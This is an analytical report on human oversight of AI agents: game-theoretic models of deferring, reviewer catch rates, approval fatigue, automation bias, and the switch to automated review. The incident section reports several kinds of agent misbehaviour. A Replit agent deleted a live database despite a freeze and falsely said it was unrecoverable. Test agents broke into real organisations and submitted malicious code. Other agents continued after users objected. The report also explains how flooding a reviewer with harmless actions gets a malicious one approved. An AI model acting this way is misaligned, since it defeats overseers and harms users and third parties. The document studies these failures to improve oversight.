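Freedman and Gleave's later *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) examined three of the game's assumptions: that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free. Minor changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that no longer defers. In the example above, if asking lowers the payoff by more than 6, the agent should act alone even when the judge is perfect.

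The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the agent knows which version its code suits, but neither can tell the other.

- Code for the old version gains 3 on the old system and loses 1 on the new one.
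- Code for the new version gains 5 on the new system and loses 5 on the old one, because it crashes the computer.

All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent always asks, the user's best policy is to approve only on the new system, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code. A request then tells the user that the agent has the new code, so the user decides whether to take the dangerous risk, while the agent takes the small one alone.

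Garber and colleagues also proved that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, the user can make every decision with no loss. This is a good reason to show approvers the evidence behind a request. But limited communication can make it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) assigns an explicit penalty to asking. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. In the main version, both get the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing.

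Overman and Bayati proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits by acting instead of asking cannot make the human worse off. If the agent and the human have identical rewards, this is true almost by definition, so most of the difficulty lies in designing the rewards. They also proved that if the agent and the human can act safely at all, there is a safe arrangement with the least possible oversight, and neither side can reduce the burden further on its own without giving up safety.

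They then trained two copies of a language model, one as the agent and one as the human, on simulated tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask in 99.4% of risky situations and only 3.9% of safe ones. This shows that a model can learn to ask selectively, but the researchers had already marked the risky situations and set the penalties. A company would have to estimate both itself. No real person took part, and nobody could override an agent that failed to ask.

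When there are several agents, the best time for one to ask a human depends on what the others are doing. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond study whether agents that would each defer to a human on their own still do so together. If two purchasing agents each expect the other to buy the last forty chairs without asking, each expects to lose the chairs by waiting for approval.

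Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider agents that work for the same busy person and lack some piece of information. Each can search old records, ask her, or do other work. In their example, agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records. Agent B has a less urgent task and only a 10% chance of finding its answer there. If only A and B are waiting, she should answer A first. If agent C is also waiting and can get its answer only from her, she should answer B first and let A search, because A will probably find its answer and leave her free for C. No method that scores each task separately can produce both orders.

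Wang and colleagues devised a policy that accounts for how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. Across 864 synthetic cases, it cut average costs by 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. They also found that an agent with other work should sometimes ask sooner, since it can do that work while it waits. An agent that asks few questions therefore isn't necessarily well designed. They modeled requests for information and assumed that the person always answers correctly.

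### Where the formula goes wrong

A company rarely knows p, and a clean record is only limited evidence that p is low. After n cases without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Lonkar calculates that showing the rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 error-free cases. Checking them would take nearly 17 days for the reviewer who checks 180 actions a day, and she would have to recognise every error she sees. The cases must also be independent, so a thousand invoices in one supplier's format would not count as a thousand cases.

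People may not agree on what counts as harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, while the cautious one considered only 45 safe.

*Correlated errors* change the value of a check. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of storing a wrong account number at the start and then using it for all 1,000 payments. The expected number of bad payments is still one, so the formula's result for each payment doesn't change. But a single early review could now prevent all the later bad payments, while a review of the last payment could prevent only that one.

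A second reviewer also adds less when both reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of harmful actions will both miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent, but up to 20% if they overlook the same things. This is a particular problem when one AI checks another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared pairs drawn from 15 models and found that the two models wrongly agreed on 13.3% of false claims.

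Another weakness is that the formula treats a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $1 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $100. That is reasonable for a large company that takes many such risks, but a small one may not survive the first bad outcome, and with an *irreversible* loss it gets no chance to correct the mistake. Lonkar proposes limits that apply however good the average result is. Software may process documents automatically only if its error rate on each critical item, such as an amount, is reliably below a fixed maximum. For an agent, the equivalent is a short list of actions that always need approval, regardless of the formula's result.

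The result also depends on whose losses count. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance that an agent wrongly cancels a furniture order. The mistake would cost the company $500 and the workshop, which has already bought the timber, $5,000. A $2 review that catches half of these errors saves the company an average of 50 cents, so the company skips it. With the workshop's loss included, the review saves an average of $5.50, which is more than it costs. This is one argument for requiring oversight by law.

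Finally, d can fall as the number of reviews rises. Luo and Leon-Garcia warn that frequent or rushed requests can make reviews worse. Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which her catch rate drops by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a limit of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when she reviewed all 125 actions, but only 42% did when she reviewed 64% of the actions, even though the software then allowed some dangerous ones without asking her.

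An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the malicious one a 40% chance of approval when the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer.

Turan assumed this decline and did not measure it in people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies limit each reviewer's workload and measure the catch rate themselves by slipping known errors into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

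## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Companies mostly have to guess how often their reviewers catch problems. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a measurement based on more than a thousand people, most of whom approved a dangerous command.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can show the user a permission prompt before it runs a command, or it can run in "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer checks each tool call and blocks those it classifies as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) used the experiment to help justify making auto mode the default on several plans.

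Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

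The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved, and allowed 6 that a tester had blocked.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and auto mode, 943 (89.6%) would have been blocked, about half a percentage point more than with auto mode alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode caught but only 5% of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands. However, the testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, which is a small sample, and a person who saw only a few doubtful cases might check them more carefully.

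Testers also did worse in longer sessions, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. At the early rate, a review that costs $2 breaks even when the expected loss is about $12, but at the later rate the expected loss must be about $40. Turan's simulation looks optimistic by comparison, since its reviewer's catch rate never fell below 20%. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If some testers reached 50 prompts because they clicked quickly from the start, fatigue explains only part of the decline.

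The experiment is evidence that people in the middle of a coding task will usually click through a permission prompt, even when the command is clearly dangerous. It is weaker evidence that 13.6% is the catch rate of human reviewers in general. Anthropic sells the product and was defending a change to it. The testers weren't trained reviewers, and they weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose if a command destroyed something. That may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. An engineer who approves changes to a bank's payment system, one at a time and under her own name, is in a very different position.

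A fair comparison with auto mode would also need the share of safe commands that each side wrongly blocks, since a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100% on this test. The 89% also depends on the choice of commands. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested auto mode on two other sets of tasks. On one, harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and 19.7% when nothing checked the commands. On the other, auto mode blocked few dangerous commands, and 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

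Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists attacks by outsiders.

Anthropic also studied real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It had a model grade how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but users were not randomly assigned to a mode. People doing riskier work may prefer to approve commands themselves, which would make manual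 approval look worse than it is.

### Rejection rates for prompts and plans

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Anthropic interprets the 3% as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Rejection rates don't measure accuracy. Suppose a user sees 1,000 prompts, two of them dangerous. She rejects both dangerous ones and 28 harmless ones that she would rather handle differently. A colleague sees the same prompts, rejects 30 harmless ones and approves both dangerous ones. Both users rejected 3% of the prompts, but she caught every dangerous one and he caught none. A perfect reviewer would reject only the two dangerous prompts, or 0.2%, and would seem less careful than either of them if judged by rejection rate.

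In the notation of the break-even formula, the rejection rate is

p·d + (1 − p)·f

where the first term covers harmful actions and the second covers good ones. Nobody can work out the catch rate, d, from the rejection rate without knowing p and f. Anthropic's experiment got around this by planting commands that it already knew were dangerous.

The same caution applies to the 39%. A user may reject a plan because it is dangerous, because it misses the point, or because reading it made her realise she wanted something else. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, since a vague request leaves more room for misunderstanding.

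Still, users who reject two plans in five are probably reading at least some of them. They can judge a plan against their own goals, which they know best, and they usually see it before the work is well under way. At this stage, the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues questioned the agent's design choices, broke large tasks into pieces and sometimes wrote the crucial code themselves, partly to have less to check and repair later.

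This is encouraging for strategic oversight, but it doesn't show how many bad plans people catch. To measure that, someone would have to plant flawed plans, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands.

### Dangers that the prompt does not show

Sometimes even an attentive user can't tell that a command is dangerous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, and a few cases involved both.

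The typical approval prompt shows a command but not what it will do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The user would have to open the script to see what that code does. Doing that for every prompt would soon take her more work than the agent saved.

Poor information cannot be the main reason for the 13.6%, because the text of the planted commands made the danger clear. Research on how people work with automation offers several other explanations.

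### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, singles out an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and gave them suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

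Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to make the system seem credible. A coding agent may gain credibility the same way without anyone intending it, because a user normally sees many harmless prompts before a dangerous one. The review cautions against applying the exact figures to hospitals, because the researchers made up the suggestions and used no real AI.

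Knowing about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough to protect reviewers from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial. According to NEJM Clinician, the 44 doctors in it had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and the group assigned flawed suggestions did significantly worse. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it reduced the damage.

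Automation bias can help when the advice is right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made participants much more likely to reach the right decision, while incorrect advice lowered their accuracy below baseline.

The same review reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to check. It also reports that explanations don't consistently reduce the bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. Having the agent explain itself may therefore not fix uninformative prompts. A description of what a command will do to the user's files may help reviewers, but a fluent justification for running it may lead them to trust a command they should reject.

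Research on earlier AI systems gives reason to doubt that adding a person always helps. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The losses were in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed better results. Combining the two helped when the person alone was better than the AI, and hurt when the AI was better. Few of these experiments resemble approving an agent's actions, but a reviewer who approves or rejects a command is also making a decision, often about a task at which the agent is more capable.

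Developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that some treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some trusted the agent more when working with unfamiliar technology. The second habit is more worrying because developers rely more on the agent when they are less able to correct it.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of 695 failures involving people and agents, includes an example of what can go unnoticed. An agent from Lovable, whose software builds apps, wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let unauthorized ones in. Nothing in the process of building and publishing the apps caught the mistake, and more than 170 apps went out with it. One of them exposed 18,697 user records.

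### Approval fatigue

Unlike automation bias, which can affect the first decision of the day, approval fatigue develops as decisions accumulate. Each harmless prompt gives the user another reason to expect that the next one will be harmless too. Reading a prompt takes effort and interrupts her, while approving it gets her back to work. After a while, she recognises the prompt by its shape and clicks before she has taken in the command, so she can miss a dangerous one because it appears in the same box with the same button.

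*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to warnings they have seen repeatedly and monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. An agent's user is nearly always busy in this way, because she is trying to finish her own project while she supervises.

A reviewer may not notice that her attention has slipped. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people who used AI in everyday life could describe times when they had overseen it less closely, but they hadn't necessarily noticed at the time. A company therefore can't rely on tired reviewers to report that they are checking less carefully.

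A similar decline may occur over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects, submitting 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The study compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between reviewers' earliest and latest reviews. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient about all code.

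Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than well-founded trust does, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. That argument is weak because reviewers mostly comment on problems, so better code would attract both more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality.

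The median time before a review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The study suggests, plausibly, that the code waited longer in a queue. If so, the delay doesn't indicate how carefully anyone read it. The study establishes that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not whether they missed more mistakes.

### The irony of automation

Fatigue goes away after a break, but automation can also weaken the knowledge and skills a reviewer needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. The better an automated system handles the routine work, the less practice the operator gets and the less she knows about what is happening at any moment. Her remaining job is to step in when the system fails, which is when she most needs that practice and knowledge.

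An operator can lose situation awareness, the grasp of what the system is doing now, within an afternoon. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers understood an agent's code less well than code they had written themselves. One developer spent quite a while working out where to make a tiny change, something like a font size. Developers also felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed a problem, because it might have changed other parts of the code.

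Reviewers also lose skill over months. Some of the best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had begun using AI to help them spot precancerous growths. Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of procedures. Afterward, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or other changes at the clinics could account for some of the drop.

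In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and put it more strongly, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and fading expertise, and early evidence that people have reduced brain connectivity while writing essays with a language model.

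Most of this research concerns people who use AI to do a task, few of whom spend their days supervising an agent. A doctor may get worse at finding growths because software finds them for her, but a person who reads and questions an agent's work doesn't necessarily lose judgement by doing so, and careful reviewing might even be good practice. The claim that people lose skills they stop using seems well supported. If an organisation hands all of the work to agents, its reviewers will eventually be people who haven't done that work for years, or have never done it.

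Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents are improving. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but only studies that follow the same overseers for years could show whether it is slower.

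### A possible feedback loop

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also suggest that poor oversight could make agents harder to oversee. Companies commonly train AI models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond to them. If tired users approve flawed work and a company counts those approvals as successes, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Users would then check the work even less closely. This could happen without any developer intending it, whenever a company relies on approval instead of properly checking that the work is correct.

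The evidence is much better for the first two steps than for the rest.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Overseers become less careful with long use | Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts; the change in Yu and colleagues' code reviewers is suggestive |
| Careless overseers approve harmful or flawed work | The testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands |
| Companies train agents on those approvals | Training on human feedback is common, but that does not establish that companies use approvals of agents' actions this way |
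| Training makes the agents' work easier to approve without making it better | Indirect: users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them |
| Easily approved work weakens oversight further | Indirect: some users mistake fluent writing or the presence of citations for accuracy |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fairly call the loop "potential", since nobody has observed the whole of it in a working product. They also describe a shift towards training models on feedback from other AI systems. That shift would weaken this loop by giving tired users less influence on training, but it would also weaken any correction that alert users provide.

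### Three incidents

Experiments can measure how often people miss a dangerous action they are shown, but in real incidents the action may never reach a person. In 60 of the 695 failures in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, nobody had a usable chance to intervene because the agent was too fast or didn't pause for approval. In another 42, an intervention or a handover to a person failed. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on even though the user had objected.

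Three well-documented incidents differ in which checks existed and where they failed.

| Incident | Limits set beforehand | Human approval of the harmful action | How people found or stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | A written order to change nothing, which the software did not enforce | Required by instruction only | The user discovered the loss and recovered the data |
| Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, 2026 | The tests were meant to have no internet access, but a connection was open | None | Anthropic searched its records later |
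| UK AI Security Institute's test, 2026 | The institute deliberately allowed internet access | None inside the institute; an outside project reviewed the change | The project refused the change, and security staff traced unusual network traffic |

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr had declared a code freeze and given the agent instructions that included eleven warnings in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent had also been explicitly told not to proceed without human approval.

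Lemkin was nominally in the loop, but the approval rule was only a sentence in a conversation, and the agent could change the live database without anyone's approval. Development and production shared that database, which SaaStr hadn't realised, and according to SaaStr, Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin never received a prompt to approve the deletion, so approval fatigue was not a cause.

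The agent then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable, but Lemkin recovered it himself. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, improving its tools for restoring data and adding a planning-only mode. SaaStr thought that the separation would have prevented the deletion, but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

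In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The tests asked each model to break into a fictional target and told it that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests. Neither company had properly checked the test setup, and nobody was monitoring the tests in real time.

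Anthropic found the three incidents only after OpenAI disclosed one of its own, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. The earliest incident dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of its report hadn't noticed anything.

The review also missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic (2026) reported in September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. It found no other cases as serious. People could not have read that many transcripts, so their role was to decide what to search for and judge the results.

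Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July, it saw the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September, after a fuller analysis, it concluded that the models had also been at fault, because they were willing to do harm to complete the task and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Organisations therefore can't rely on the agent to notice when a limit has failed.

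A person approving each action might not have prevented the incidents. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, which would have meant a lot of prompts to read carefully, and an approver who believed the test was sealed off would have had little reason to object to an attack on what looked like a fictional company. When Anthropic later tested automated checks on the records, its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and auto mode's reviewer would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

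The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity test in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. The project's maintainer refused it, so a human check worked, though AISI had not arranged it.

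AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

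According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the maintainer had help from Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who had warned that the code was malicious. Demir didn't know he was dealing with an AI agent, and at one point he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that he had been right.

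His situation was almost the opposite of the one Anthropic's testers faced. He had one change to examine, no task of his own that depended on approving it, and time to test what the code did. Those conditions probably helped, but one success can't show how often such a review would work, and the reviewers Yu and colleagues studied were also examining proposed changes to public projects.

AISI itself wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. In October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs its tests. In a further investigation, AISI (2026) examined how the model's own failures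 had contributed, and insisted that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

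## How the burden of oversight changes the way agents are deployed

Answering a permission prompt takes a few seconds, but the agent does nothing until somebody answers. If an engineer starts a seven-hour job at 10 p.m. and goes to bed, a prompt at 10:05 stops the work until morning. Users have dealt with this by allowing more actions in advance or switching the prompts off, and the vendors of at least two coding agents have since stopped showing most prompts by default.

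### How users got rid of the prompts

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve actions by default, which Anthropic says could mean dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users who wanted fewer prompts could click "don't ask again", write a rule allowing a type of command to run without a prompt, or turn off all prompts by starting in "bypass permissions" mode.

By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Few kept their rules narrow. About 5% of users had allowed any shell command. Another 43% had allowed any command run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files or upload data.

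Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. The 62% includes both people who clicked once and people who skip every check. The 25% is more informative, but it counts sessions, so a fairly small group of heavy users could account for most of it. Some of them may work in isolated environments, where a bad command does little harm.

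A broad permission can outlast the annoyance that led someone to grant it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents in May and June, reports that users of Anthropic's Claude Cowork could not revoke its access to a folder once they had let it read or delete files there. New sessions started without that access, but the agent still had it when a user reopened an old session.

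Employers face the same pressure from their staff. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, hated approval prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built a workaround in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over Slack. Anthropic says permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto, a software company, towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their stories illustrate the pattern but don't show how common it is.

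### The change of default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most of the prompts. Anthropic also stopped charging customers on those plans for the reviewer's extra processing. Enterprise customers and people who used Claude Code through cloud providers had to opt in at first. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a later release made auto mode the built-in starting mode on every plan.

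On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, again for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email enterprise administrators before changing their organisations' default. The safety data that Anthropic published with the original change, including the experiment with 1,053 testers, cover only Claude Code, so they are much weaker evidence about an agent that handles someone's email or documents.

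Whether the new default adds oversight depends on what a user did before. Auto mode adds a check for programmers who had allowed every Python command, because it sets aside rules that broad, but it removes one for programmers who read each prompt carefully. Users who had already set bypass mode as their default see no change unless they accept a one-time invitation to switch, so the new default may help least in the sessions that had the least oversight.

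Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has also made automated review the default for new users. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once, whereas some enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. The figures are hard to compare because one counts chats and the other counts actions, and because the agent often tries something else when the reviewer blocks an action, without interrupting the user.

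Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Zhou once started an agent at 10 p.m. that ran until 5 a.m. with nobody watching, and in the morning he checked the three code changes it had proposed.

### Do experienced users oversee agents better, or less?

The best evidence on how people's habits change comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions and measured how often users let the agent run with full auto-approval and how often they interrupted a turn, which is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. For agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models, the researchers could see only individual tool calls. They had Claude judge from the context of each call how complex the task was and whether a person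 was involved.

| Measure | Newer users or the simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks | What the percentage counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full auto-approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) | Claude Code sessions |
| Interruption by the user | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% | Claude Code turns |
| Some human involvement | 87% | 67% | Tool calls by customers' agents |

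Anthropic interprets the first two rows as a change in how users oversee agents. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced one lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* takes a more sceptical view of the same figures, observing that experienced users give agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

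The sceptical reading seems closer to the evidence. Even experienced users interrupt only about 9% of turns, and the most common reasons have little to do with danger. In 32% of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or correcting the agent, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the interruption rate mostly measures how often users steer the agent. It also can't show whether the people who stopped approving each action are the ones who interrupt.

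The figures also do not necessarily show individuals changing their habits. The study covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time it came out five months later had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted the agent more from the start. As Anthropic acknowledges, the product also defaulted to manual approval, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted.

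One explanation for the drop in human involvement on complex tasks is that approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. Anthropic adds that these tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, though it could not measure experience in this part of the data.

Across all the tool calls, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. That is an upper bound on the involvement visible in the data. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements, Claude was nearly always right when it said nobody was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement wrongly, for instance when the agent was only moderating a user's message. However, some customers may review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

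Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. This average and the 73% don't show whether a person was involved in the irreversible calls. Both figures would be the same if all of them had gone ahead unsupervised.

The evidence is stronger that people have kept some strategic oversight. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work.

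A user who decides what to build may still have little idea of what the agent does to build it. On average, each prompt set off about ten actions and 2,400 words of output, though some set off over 100 actions. Reading that much output would take ten minutes at 240 words a minute, and a typical session has about four such exchanges. If experienced users interrupt 9% of turns and each turn contains ten actions, they step in about once every 110 actions. This figure is rough because it combines two studies.

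Agents do not necessarily do worse work when people intervene less. Among Anthropic staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes. The success rate also leaves out damage outside the task, such as a deleted file that nobody has noticed is missing.

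Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It pauses over twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As users approve fewer actions, they depend more on the agent to raise problems itself. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be pausing at the right moments.

Together, the studies show that people approve fewer individual actions as they gain experience but still set most of the goals. They don't show that experienced users catch more of the actions that matter.

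### How much faster the work gets

Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, auto mode users submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). It gave no details of the comparison, and people chose for themselves whether to use auto mode. If the engineers who switched to auto mode were already submitting an average of ten pull requests a week, and those who didn't switch were submitting eight, auto mode users would submit 25% more even if switching had no effect.

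Comparing developers with their own earlier output avoids much of this problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had set a target of doubling pull requests per engineer. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI tools, then kept rising with use, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. This measures the effect of AI tools in general, and removing approval prompts from a tool people already use might add much less.

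The workload per code reviewer doubled over the same period. Within months of the target being set, automated review covered more changes than human review did. So the burden that leads people to switch off prompts can reappear later in the work, and the company may respond in much the same way, by giving the checking to software.

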